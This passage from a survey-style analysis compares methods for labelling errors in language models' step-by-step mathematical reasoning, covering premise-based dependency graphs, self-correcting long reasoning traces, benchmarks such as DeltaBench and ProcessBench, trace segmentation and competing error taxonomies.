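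Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the premises to the earlier steps that a step actually needs. The set must be large enough for a grader to check the step from it alone, and small enough that removing any member would make the check impossible. Their method has four stages:

1. **Find the premises.** For each step, a language model reads the question and the solution so far, and lists the premises.
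2. **Check the mathematics.** The model sees the step by itself and looks for incorrect calculations.
3. **Check the logic.** The model sees the question, the premises and the step. It assumes that the premises are correct and decides whether the step follows from them.
4. **Find the inherited errors.** A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but has an incorrect premise, the program labels it an accumulation error.

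Applied by hand to the greatest common factor attempt, the method gives these labels:

| Step | Premises | Calculation | Logic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (200,000 = 2⁹·5⁴) | The question | Wrong | No separate fault | Native error |
| 8 (the power of 5 in 20! is 4) | Steps 3 and 4 | Right | Follows | Correct |
| 14 (the lowest powers are 9 and 4) | Steps 2, 12 and 13 | Nothing to calculate | Follows | Inherited error |
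| 15 (the greatest common factor is 320,000) | Steps 13 and 14 | Right | Follows | Inherited error |

The model that checks step 14 only has to determine whether 9 and 4 follow from the factorisations it is given. It doesn't need the information that step 2 was wrong, because the program keeps track of earlier errors. The program gives step 15 its label because step 14 already counts as incorrect.

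### Results with and without premises

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of training problems, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions. The dataset has 203 solutions with a correct final answer, 214 with a wrong one, and 190 originally correct solutions in which GPT-4o inserted a mistake and changed the later steps to match.

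Of the 1,505 wrong steps, 764 are native errors and 741 are inherited, so the choice between the error-carried-forward rule and the strict rule would affect almost half of them. The labels came from another language model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the error labels in 5 and the premises in 4.

The instructions to o1-preview may have blurred the distinction. They classify a step that "uses a wrong value of a variable" as a logical inconsistency, which is a native error, and a step that uses a wrong intermediate result as an accumulation error. The first description was probably meant for steps that misquote an earlier value. But step 14 correctly copies a wrong value from step 2, so it could fit either description.

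In the baseline, a model received the question, all the earlier steps and the step to be judged in a single prompt, and classified that step as correct, a mathematical error, a logical error or an accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven models on four problem sets, and counted mathematical and logical errors together as native errors when scoring the answers. Checking steps against their premises gave higher average accuracy than the baseline in 27 of the 28 comparisons. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. The exception was the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy on MATH fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

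The improvement was largest for inherited errors. The next table shows the share of each kind of step that two models labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with a wrong final answer.

| Model | Steps it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises it had found | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
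| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises it had found | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Part of the gap may come from the baseline's prompt. It defines accumulation errors but tells the model to focus only on whether the current step is valid, and a step with an inherited error is valid on its own. In a fairer baseline, the model would get all the earlier steps and judge only validity, and the same program would identify the inherited errors. The gain on native errors is better evidence that irrelevant steps distract a model.

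The method also makes models reject more good steps. On MATH solutions with a correct final answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. If most solutions in a dataset are sound, these losses could outweigh the gains on flawed ones.

Errors that GPT-4o had inserted were easier to find than natural ones. With premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in the altered GSM8K solutions and 65.2% in the solutions that were wrong to begin with. Tests that rely on inserted errors therefore tend to overstate how well a model finds natural ones.

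### Hard cases

Suppose step 15 had used the false exponent and also multiplied wrongly, giving 2⁹·5⁴ = 310,000. Mukherjee and colleagues would label it a native error, because their program checks for incorrect premises only when a step is otherwise sound. The step is also wrong under the strict rule, and under error carried forward the student loses a mark for the new slip. All three verdicts are reasonable, but the label "native error" doesn't show that the step would have been false even with correct arithmetic.

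It is better to record separately whether each step follows from its premises and whether those premises are correct. A dataset with both labels can support either marking rule, since error carried forward uses only the first label and the strict rule requires a step to pass on both.

A step can also reach a true result from a false premise, as part of step 14 does. According to step 2, 200,000 has four factors of 5, but it has five. Since 20! has only four, the lowest power of 5 is 4 in either case. If the claim about the lowest power had its own step, Mukherjee and colleagues would still label it an accumulation error, and it would count as incorrect in *Hard2Verify* because it builds on an incorrect step. A grader who checks only whether statements are true would accept it.

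*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses separate labels for correct and wrong conclusions drawn from false premises. The same distinction would help in mathematics. The claim about the power of 5 is true but unsupported, so it shouldn't be counted as a false statement, though a proof that depends on it still needs repair.

Two mistakes can cancel out. If step 14 gave the lowest powers as 6 and 4 instead of 9 and 4, it would be a second native error, because 6 and 4 don't follow from the factorisations in steps 2 and 12. But they are the true values, so step 15 would give the right answer, 2⁶·5⁴ = 40,000. Under a dependency graph, steps 2, 14 and 15 would all count as wrong, although steps 14 and 15 contain no false statement. A grader checking whether each statement is true would find only the error in step 2, and final-answer grading would find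 none.

The exam mark schemes explained in Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980* use the abbreviation "nfww" ("not from wrong working") for this situation. It lets an examiner refuse credit for a right answer that came from a faulty method. The grader still can't tell whether the 6 was a copying slip or a correction the model never mentioned.

A grader can also count a repeated mistake twice. If the model had written "recall that 200,000 = 2⁹·5⁴" after step 13, the check on the mathematics would evaluate the false equation without context and report a second native error, even though the model had made no new mistake. In *AudioProcessBench*, a mere restatement like this can count as correct, and SQA tells markers not to penalise a repeated error within the same question. To avoid double counting, the grader should label the restatement as inherited.

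Steps often don't state their premises. Zhang and colleagues note in *DAG-Math* that the link between two conclusions may be implicit if the model writes only the conclusions. Step 14 doesn't mention step 2, but it clearly takes the exponent 9 from there, because that exponent appears nowhere else. The source of the exponent 4 is ambiguous because it appears in both factorisations.

A step may also rely on an unstated assumption that no earlier step made. For example, a solution might divide x² + x = 0 by x without ruling out x = 0. The error then originates in the step that divides.

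*Hard2Verify* has a similar rule for missing cases. If a proof covers only the positive integers but a later step extends the result to all positive numbers, annotators mark that step and any step that depends on it. If the whole proof leaves out a case, they mark the last step, since that is the only step that presents the proof as complete.

### Costs and failures of dependency graphs

The method uses three queries per step, one to find the premises and two to check the step, while the baseline uses one. For the sixteen steps of the greatest common factor attempt, the method needs about 48 queries instead of 16.

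Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about every pair of steps separately. A solution with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means 120 questions for this attempt before any checking begins. This method also made the results worse. On GSM8K solutions with a correct answer, the share of GPT-4o's reported premises that were genuine fell from 89% to 75%, because it often listed steps that mattered only indirectly.

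When Mukherjee and colleagues asked models for all the premises at once, the best models found most of them. Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the premises in MATH solutions, but only 70% of those it listed were genuine. The researchers consider missing a premise more serious than listing an extra one, because an extra premise doesn't prevent anyone from checking the step.

That is true of the check on the logic, but an extra link can also spread an error label to steps that don't depend on the error. If the model wrongly listed step 2 as a premise of step 3, the program would label step 3 an inherited error. The label would then pass through the steps that count prime factors to step 12, and the program would mark ten correct steps as wrong.

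Leaving out a premise link causes the opposite failure. If step 2 is not listed among the premises of step 14, the exponent 9 in step 14 has no source. A careful checker would call this a native error. A checker that missed the gap would accept step 14 and then find no inherited error in step 15.

Despite these risks, finding the premises wasn't the main limit on accuracy in PERL. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K was 78.7% with the dataset's premises and 79.8% with the premises it found itself. But PERL's solutions are short, averaging 7.3 steps, and their graphs are close to a single line, with a longest chain of about 6. Most steps after a mistake in such a solution probably depend on it, so a false link matters little. In the greatest common factor attempt, 11 of the 13 steps after the mistake don't depend on it.

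The approach is still in use. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for examining a model's reasoning, uses GPT-5 to find the premises with almost the same prompt, but only for steps that it classes as verifiable.

Graphs of longer arguments need more checking. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, a model builds a graph of the numbered results in each paper. A program then looks for circular dependencies and links to nonexistent results, and a further audit flags suspicious links for review. The researchers drop and record the circular or broken links that they can't trust. This makes the graph usable, but if a dropped link connected a mistake to a later result, that result will look sound.

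*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a method that can catch inherited errors without such links by checking each step against only the claims that have already passed. Once step 2 fails, the exponent 9 has no support, so step 14 should fail too, and then step 15. The resulting labels match those of the strict rule, but a failed check doesn't by itself show whether the step made a new mistake or inherited an old one.

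## Long reasoning traces that backtrack and correct themselves

A mistake in a finished solution usually stays there and carries into the steps that depend on it. But before a reasoning model writes up its solution, it produces a long reasoning trace with false starts, checks and corrections. In the trace, the model may state a false result, use it for several paragraphs, then write "wait" and take it back. Labelling rules designed for finished solutions don't cover mistakes that the model later takes back.

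Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, reproduce part of a trace by Qwen3-8B. The problem, from the 2024 AIME, comes down to finding the smallest positive integer m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². The model tries m = 2 + 17t and reaches the equation 15·17t ≡ −16 (mod 17²). The right-hand side should be −17, because the model has lost the 1 in m⁴ + 1. The next four lines, paraphrased, are:

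- The right-hand side is not divisible by 17, so there is no solution?
- But that contradicts Hensel's lemma? (The lemma guarantees a solution here.)
- Wait, maybe the error is in the initial steps.
- There must be a solution, so the mistake must be in expanding (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1.

A grader could mark the first line as an inherited error because it follows from the false equation, but the question mark shows that the model is only proposing the conclusion. The third line, where the model looks for the mistake because the conclusion is absurd, makes no claim that could be false. Dividing the trace at line breaks splits this one thought into four steps.

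The model's final answer was 134, and the correct answer is 110. Both numbers satisfy the divisibility condition, but 134 is not the smallest that does. The model evidently recovered from the lost 1 and failed for another reason, so a first-error index that pointed to the lost 1 would identify a mistake that did not cause the wrong answer.

### Whether a repaired mistake is an error

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, give a complete trace with a label for each step. The problem lists the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second highest average speed. The trace has 11 steps, numbered from 1:

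- In steps 1 to 4, the model sets up the problem.
- In step 5, it calculates Briana's speed as 4/2.5 = 0.625. The correct value is 1.6.
- In steps 6 and 7, it ranks the runners using 0.625 and puts Carla second.
- In step 8, it rechecks every speed, but divides 2.5 by 4 for Briana, gets 0.625 again and accepts the ranking.
- In step 9, it finds the mistake, corrects the speed to 1.6 and puts Briana second.
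- In steps 10 and 11, it confirms this and gives the right answer.

The number of wrong steps depends on how a grader treats the mistake and its repair:

| Rule | Steps marked wrong | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every step from the first error onwards is wrong | 5 to 11 | 64% |
| A step is wrong if it contains a mistake or builds on one | 5 to 8 | 36% |
| A step is wrong only if it makes a new mistake | 5 and 8 | 18% |
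| A step is wrong only if the model never corrects it | None | 0% |

The first rule is hard to defend for traces that correct themselves, because it counts the correcting step as wrong. Yang and colleagues use the second rule. The third rule is error carried forward.

A reasonable argument for the fourth rule is that nothing false remains at the end, which is enough for a reader who cares only about the model's final position. But the rule makes the label for step 5 depend on step 9, so a PRM that scores steps as they appear couldn't apply it. A PRM that approved 4/2.5 = 0.625 because a later step might correct it would also be a poor guide for a search. The rule would also hide how often a model makes mistakes.

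It makes more sense to judge the step and the solution separately. Step 5 is false whatever happens later, so its label should be "wrong". The solution can still count as sound if the model retracts the mistake and the final argument doesn't depend on it.

### Labels after a mistake and after its correction

Yang and colleagues turned their view into two rules for a language model that labels traces. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

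Neither rule covers a true step unrelated to the mistake, such as the count of the multiples of 5 in the greatest common factor attempt. The prompt given to the labelling model omits the condition that the step must build on the mistake, and tells the model to assign 0 to any later step that neither corrects the mistake nor introduces a new idea. Taken literally, this would mark all 11 unrelated steps in that attempt as wrong. The prompt also tells the model to judge the last step only by whether the answer matches the known one.

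OpenAI's o1 produced the labels. When people reviewed its labels and the reasons it gave, they accepted 96.3%, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. They saw each verdict before judging for themselves, which may have made them more likely to agree. In the runners example, o1 marked step 4 correct, but a stricter reviewer could reject that label. In that step, the model infers that each runner kept a constant speed because the problem gives only total distances and times. That doesn't follow, although nothing later depends on it.

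Yang and colleagues tested how existing PRMs handle repairs, using two sets of solutions with right final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made a mistake and fixed it.

| PRM | Accepted when every step was correct | Accepted when the model had repaired a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 79% | 27% |

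Yang and colleagues treat the lower figures as failures, which is fair only if a repaired mistake doesn't count against a solution. Under the *ProcessBench* rule, these solutions contain a wrong step, so a PRM should reject them.

Yang and colleagues then trained their own PRM on 1.7 million labelled samples. When it chose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it picked a correct answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best existing PRM. A smaller experiment tested whether the labels after the first error had helped. With the same solutions, using those labels raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates. But when a PRM trained only up to the first error was given extra solutions to make up for the missing labels, it did as well or better with 16 or more candidates. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the later labels kept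 an advantage of only one or two problems. They seem to help mainly by providing more training data per solution.

Sampled labels are also less reliable for traces like these, because a completer that checks its work corrects more false steps. Yang and colleagues labelled the same traces with two completers, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. The labels matched for 79% of the steps, and matched less often on longer traces.

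### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 hand-labelled long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 cover mathematics, 373 cover programming, and the rest cover science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

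Traces of this length have too many paragraphs for people to label each one. He et al. first split each trace into steps at the blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections that each cover one subtask, giving the first and last step of each section and a short summary. If a section had more than 50 steps, they divided it again. The traces have 2 to 53 sections, with an average of 16.

Annotators gave each section four tags:

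- **Strategy shift.** Does the section introduce a new method, and at which step?
- **Usefulness.** Does the reasoning help to reach the right answer?
- **Correctness.** Does the section contain an error? If so, the annotator records the first wrong step, explains the error and supplies a correction.
- **Reflection.** Does the model reconsider earlier work, where does it begin to do so, and is the reflection correct?

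Separate tags for correctness and usefulness suit a trace better than a single label, because an abandoned approach can be correct but not useful. But each section has only one correctness tag. In the runners example, GPT-4 could reasonably have put steps 7 to 9 in one section, since all three check the speeds. That section would be tagged "wrong" even though it contains the repair as well as the failed check.

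About 67.8% of the reflections in DeltaBench were useless, meaning that they didn't lead to the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of effective ones, and all the models did better in mathematics than in other subjects. (He and colleagues also judged 27% of the reasoning redundant.)

The 67.8% figure probably overstates how often reflection fails in ordinary use. Before the human annotation, He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces likely to contain errors. The models had answered about 72% of the mathematics questions correctly, so the selection favoured the minority of traces that failed. A reflection in such a trace can fix a real mistake without leading to the right answer, because the model goes wrong elsewhere. Under the definition, a check that confirms a correct result also doesn't clearly count as a success.

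He et al. also tested how well models could find the wrong sections. They calculated the usual F1, not the balanced version, for each trace and averaged the scores. The best critic model, GPT-4-turbo, scored 40.8%. On average, it found 57.2% of the wrong sections in a trace, but only 37.4% of the sections it flagged were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4% and o1-preview 27.0%, so being a reasoning model was no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models.

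The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2% when a section counted as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the mean. It scored 46.5%, higher than any of the critics, when the sections with the lowest 5% of all scores counted as wrong. He and colleagues rejected the second cut-off because it forces a PRM to label a fixed share of sections wrong. Their ranking of PRMs below critics therefore depends on the choice of cut-off.

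More recent models have improved on these results only a little. Wang and colleagues report in *Reasoning Jury* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4% by DeltaBench's own measure, while three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that debated their verdicts scored 47.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a balanced F1 of 58.4 on DeltaBench, compared with 73.7 on *Hard2Verify*. Long traces may be harder to judge than finished proofs, but DeltaBench's labels may also be less consistent, and the scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

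### Mistakes that later reasoning never escapes

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, define a thinking trap as a wrong commitment that severely restricts the reasoning after it. It can be a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification. The trap index is the number of the earliest segment that contains a trap. Minor arithmetic slips don't count, so a trace can have a first-error index without a trap index.

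In one example, a model working on a geometry problem assumes that the corners of a polygon lie on a circle. The later calculations may all be consistent with that assumption, so checking them wouldn't reveal the flaw.

Chen and colleagues gave a language model, GLM-4.7, each trace and the correct answer. They used it to locate the trap, classify the reasoning as "escaped successfully" or "did not escape", and identify the segment where any escape happened. The runners example could fit this scheme as a mistake at step 5 with an escape at step 9, though a strict reader would call step 5 only a slip.

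The study examined 484 failed attempts by four models at competition problems and found traps in 89% of them. The share was 93% for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, and 80% for the largest, GPT-OSS-120B. Two people checked 100 of GLM-4.7's labels and agreed with 93% of them.

The prompt may have inflated these shares. GLM-4.7's instruction was to "identify exactly one trap", and permission to give an empty answer came only at the end. A model that is told the final answer is wrong and instructed to find the cause is likely to find one. The labels also sometimes conflicted with the answers. Of 4,680 labelled traces, 406 had a right answer even though GLM-4.7 had labelled the trap as never escaped. Chen and colleagues removed these from their training data, along with 270 traces that had a wrong answer and no labelled trap, although an ordinary slip could explain those 270.

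Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers cut failed traces short and had the model continue. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer in 17.5% of continuations when the cut removed the trap, 6.7% when the cut came later, at a point where the model was already questioning or checking its work, and 4.3% when the cut came at a random point. The model was evidently more likely to succeed when it could avoid the mistake than when it had to correct it.

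Some of that advantage may come from cutting earlier. Traps tend to occur early in a trace, with 44.4% in the first fifth, so removing one usually leaves the model more freedom than a random cut does. A random cut at the same depth would be a fairer comparison. Even with the trap removed, more than four fifths of the continuations failed, so the trap was rarely the only obstacle.

### Backtracking in right and wrong traces

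Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi labeled retractions without judging whether each claim was true. They collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and treated each non-empty line as a segment. The same model, with its extended reasoning turned off, classified each segment as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting, and assigned a confidence to each option.

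The severity score is the labeller's confidence, from 0 to 100, that a segment is a backtrack. Confidence differs from severity, since a labeller can be certain that a trivial correction is a backtrack. Segments with higher scores tend to contain more explicit reconsideration, but there are no human labels to check the scale against. DeltaBench also gives a reason for caution when a model labels its own traces.

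The next table covers the 2024 problems. A backtrack counts if it scores at least 50, and the ranges show how the result changes if the threshold rises to 60. A burst is a group of two or more backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before.

| | Traces with a right answer | Traces with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | About 2,500 words | About 3,500 words |
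| Average number of bursts (threshold of 50) | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Share of segments in the last twentieth that are backtracks | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |

Most successful traces contain at least one clear backtrack, so rejecting every trace that backtracks would discard most of the right answers. In failed traces, however, the model keeps backtracking until the end. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found the same difference in bursts with two other models and two other problem sets.

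This doesn't show that late backtracking causes failure. Most wrong answers come from hard problems, which may also make a model backtrack more, whether or not its answer is right. The labels also added little to a simple length limit. On the 2024 problems, 73.2% of all traces had a right answer. Discarding traces longer than 12,000 words raised the share among the remaining traces to 80.6%. A filter based on bursts discarded more traces but raised it only to 77.8%. A single severe backtrack is also a weak sign of failure. On the same problems, about 55% of the segments that scored from 60 to 70 came from traces with a wrong answer.

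### Dividing a long trace into steps

These projects use very different units. The sizes below are calculated from published averages or medians, so they are approximate.

| Source | Where a unit ends | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | At every line break | 22 words |
| Wang and colleagues (*Reasoning Jury*) | At a blank line that follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark | 85 tokens |
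| Chen and colleagues | At a paragraph break, with short paragraphs merged | At least 200 characters |
| He and colleagues | Where GPT-4 ends a group of blank-line steps | 276 tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | Where a trained model marks a break | 410 tokens on MATH problems |

The minimum of 200 characters prevents a lone "Wait" from becoming a step, but it can also put a doubt in the same step as the claim being doubted, or a mistake in the same step as its correction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong commitment can spread over several segments. A cut based on the trap index may then remove too much or too little.

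Splitting a trace at every blank line can cut through computer code, a list of cases or an algebraic derivation, and the punctuation rule in *Reasoning Jury* addresses this problem. A sentence that ends "we have:" stays with the equation it introduces, because the rule doesn't allow a cut after a colon. But if the equation doesn't end with a full stop, the next paragraph joins the same step, so a long run of displayed equations could become a single step. The rule also finds no boundaries in a trace that uses only single line breaks.

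A language model can divide a trace by meaning, which neither of these rules attempts. Wang and colleagues decided against using one because the boundaries changed when they ran the model again, and because the model might alter the text while copying it. For DeltaBench, He and colleagues avoided the copying problem by having GPT-4 name only the first and last step of each section. Their method could still produce different sections on a second run. That matters little for DeltaBench, since everyone uses the same published sections, but it would matter to anyone comparing error rates on newly divided traces.

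Yang and colleagues trained a model to write its own step breaks, using about 2,000 traces that another model had divided into steps. They also tested their PRM on traces from a different model, which they divided using two simpler rules. The PRM chose a right answer for 53.3% of the 2024 AIME problems when they cut the traces at words that signal reflection, and for 50.0% when they cut at blank lines. That is a difference of one problem out of 30, so the exact boundaries made little difference here, as was the case for choosing among shorter solutions.

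### The trace and the final write-up

A reasoning model's trace needs different error labels from the solution it then writes for the reader. The solution presents its claims as established, so a false line in it is an error. The trace records a search, where it is normal for the model to propose a false conjecture, test it and reject it. A grader of the trace therefore needs to know whether a claim was false when the model wrote it, whether and where the model retracted it, and whether the final answer still depends on it.

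A flawless write-up also doesn't show that the trace was sound. Wang and colleagues used a jury of four language models to examine 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super on the 2026 AIME. Traces with a right answer averaged about one defect, including 0.17 that the jury called fatal, while traces with a wrong answer averaged 4.86, including 2.31 fatal ones. A fatal defect in a trace with a right answer could be a mistake that the model later repaired, an error that led to the right answer by luck, or a false alarm. Nobody has checked the jury's judgments by hand.

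Some developers hide their models' reasoning or publish only a summary, which may leave out the false starts that a grader would need to see. Chen and colleagues list hidden reasoning among the limits of their method, because the method has to divide the trace and cut it short. They, Yang and colleagues, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi all use traces from open models. Outside researchers can grade the write-ups of GPT-5 and other models with hidden reasoning, as *Hard2Verify* does, but they can't count the mistakes that the models corrected along the way.

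## Types of step error

Labeling a step "wrong" shows where a solution fails but not how. The kind of error matters when fixing the model, because a calculator would help a model that adds badly but not one that misreads the question. Several projects have therefore sorted errors into types. Their lists range from four to 23 types, and no two divide errors the same way.

### Six types and how to tell them apart

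A calculation error is an arithmetic or algebraic operation with the wrong result. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had olympiad veterans grade eleven models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. One problem asks for which k a sum of kth powers is always divisible by n + 1. To test k = 4 with n = 7, DeepSeek-R1 needed the value of

1⁴ + 7⁴ + 21⁴ + 35⁴ + 35⁴ + 21⁴ + 7⁴ + 1⁴.

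A grader can test for a calculation error by repeating the operation on the same numbers, without seeing the problem. In one solution, a model calculated a sum as 1,894,391 and ruled out k = 4 because that number is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. The terms come in equal pairs, so the sum has to be even, and the model could have rejected its odd result at once.

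A solution misreads the problem if it ignores, adds or changes a condition. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, give an example about a friend with at least 200 eggs. Packing the eggs in boxes of 12 leaves one over, and so does packing them in boxes of 13. Asked for the smallest possible number of eggs, a model answered 12 × 13 + 1 = 157. The arithmetic is right, so repeating it would not reveal the error, but 157 is less than 200. The correct answer is 2 × 156 + 1 = 313. A wrong step counts as a misreading if it would be right had the problem said what the model seems to have assumed. Here, 157 would be a reasonable answer without the minimum of 200.

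A misapplied concept is a real theorem, formula or definition used where it doesn't hold. For example, the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product. Applying this rule to −1 and −1 would give −1 ≥ 1, which is false. A solver can make this mistake even after reading the problem correctly, so the grader has to check whether the problem meets the theorem's conditions.

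A logical gap is a conclusion that may be true but does not follow from what the solution has stated or justified. Suppose a solution applies the same inequality to a and b without showing that they are non-negative. The solution has a gap if they are in fact non-negative, because the inequality is then true, but it has misapplied the theorem if they are negative.

A missing case is a possibility that the argument leaves out while presenting its result as complete. A grader can try to distinguish it from other gaps by naming what is missing and checking whether an extra paragraph would repair the proof without changing the existing lines. In the flawed solution to x² + x = 0, the missing case is x = 0.

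One proof that Petrov and colleagues reproduce contains an error that could be classified in two ways. The task was to prove that every polynomial with a certain property has a nonreal root. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed that (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n), whose roots are all real, lacks the property, and then concluded that every polynomial with only real roots lacks it. Generalising from one example is a logical gap. But the argument works for any polynomial whose roots are all positive, so a grader could also say that the proof omits the case of roots with mixed signs.

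A hallucinated fact or theorem is one that the model invented and the solution presents as established. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the last olympiad problem, which is about sharing cupcakes, four times. In every attempt, it cited works that Petrov and colleagues could not find. It used one of them to support a "Fair Partition Lemma" that would have settled the problem immediately. Searching for the source helps distinguish an invented theorem from a misapplied one, which appears in textbooks but has conditions that the solution fails to meet. If the result is obscure, a failed search does not prove that it was invented, but the solution still needs to include a proof.

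### Five lists side by side

The table below compares these six types with five published lists. Zheng and colleagues gave the annotators of *ProcessBench* four categories. Petrov and colleagues also used four, and *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used five for solutions to competition problems by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. He and colleagues sorted the errors in DeltaBench into 23 types in eight groups. Yoshida and colleagues sorted 583 failed attempts at MATH problems by Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, into 21 classes.

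The placements follow the published definitions, but many are judgement calls. Brackets mark a category chosen only because no other is closer to the error.

| Type | *ProcessBench* | DeltaBench | Petrov and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Yoshida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | Mathematical | Calculation: numerical, formula, parameter, unit | Algebra/arithmetic | Calculation; inequality manipulation | Numerical calculation; algebraic operation; miscounting; magnitude or order; inappropriate processing, such as rounding |
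| Misread problem | Conceptual; completeness | Understanding: problem misunderstanding | (Assumption) | (Logical fallacy) | Misread figure or table; ignored condition; added condition; misinterpreted condition; misinterpreted range or quantity; faulty reasoning about conditions |
| Misapplied concept | Conceptual; mathematical | Understanding: conceptual misunderstanding. Knowledge: theorem, definition | (Logic) | (Logical fallacy) | Confused concepts; inappropriate theorem; misapplied formula |
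| Logical gap | Logical; completeness | Logical: reasoning, premise, consistency | Logic; assumption | Solution by guess; circular reasoning; logical fallacy | Incorrect implication; incorrect pattern |
| Missing case | Completeness | Completeness: boundary omission | (Logic) | (Logical fallacy) | (Incorrect implication) |
| Hallucinated fact or theorem | (Mathematical or conceptual) | Knowledge: factual. Special cases: hallucination | (Assumption) | (Logical fallacy) | Misremembered theorem or formula |
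| Wrong strategy | (Logical) | Logical: strategy | Creativity | None | Inappropriate strategy |
| Faulty checking or reporting | None | Completeness: reflection, summary. Formal: symbol, formatting | None | None | Wrong final answer selected; transcription mistake |
| Not a mathematical error | None | Special cases: redundancy. Programming: syntax, function, data type | None | None | Correct or non-error |

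Studies can use similar names for different mistakes. Yoshida and colleagues count a misapplied formula as a logical error and a misremembered one as a gap in knowledge, while He and colleagues count a misapplied formula as a calculation error. The two studies' shares of "calculation errors" are therefore not comparable, even if both graded the same solutions.

A wrong strategy is hard to assign to a single step. One olympiad problem asks whether Alice or Bob can force a win in a game. Most models argued that Bob can, although Alice has a winning strategy. Petrov and colleagues classify this as a failure of creativity, meaning the model never found the right approach. The argument must contain a false or unjustified step, but correcting that step would not produce a proof, because the claim is false.

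### One mistake under several types

In the cosine problem from *ProcessBench*, the solution uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). There are several plausible explanations:

- The correct identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), so the model may have recalled the formula without its minus sign.
- It may have confused cosine with sine, since sin θ = sin(180° − θ) is true.
- It may have misunderstood symmetry. The solution appeals to symmetry about 180°, but 180° − θ is the reflection of θ about 90°.
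- It may have made the identity up. The solution introduces it with "we know that" and gives no proof.

Any grader can confirm that the identity is false, because cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about 0.88. But the explanations all lead to the same line of text, so a grader can't tell from the text which is right. Three of the four *ProcessBench* categories fit: mathematical (a wrong formula), logical (an invalid deduction from symmetry) and conceptual (a misunderstanding of symmetry). In DeltaBench, the line could be a formula error, a theorem error, a conceptual misunderstanding or a hallucination, each of which belongs to a different group.

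Step 2 of the greatest common factor attempt has the same problem, since its error could be a slip or a false recollection. The correct form of 200,000 is 2·10⁵, so the model may have attached the exponent 5 to the wrong number. In DeltaBench, the error would be either numerical or factual.

Classifying errors is difficult partly because some types describe the text and others describe a cause. A grader can see that a proof omits a case, but has to guess whether a false formula came from a slip, a misconception or an invention. Grading would be more reliable if graders first recorded whether the text contains a false statement, an inference that doesn't follow, or an omission. The suspected cause could be a separate, optional label. Graders would then have no reason to disagree about step 2 or the cosine identity, since both are false statements.

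Zheng and colleagues did not ask annotators to label error types. They offered their four categories as typical examples and encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise for anything else, citing "the intractability of intentional categorization". They don't elaborate, but the cosine example shows how hard it can be to choose one category. Types were also unnecessary for *ProcessBench*, since the task is only to locate the first error. Requiring a type label would have given annotators something else to disagree about without changing the score.

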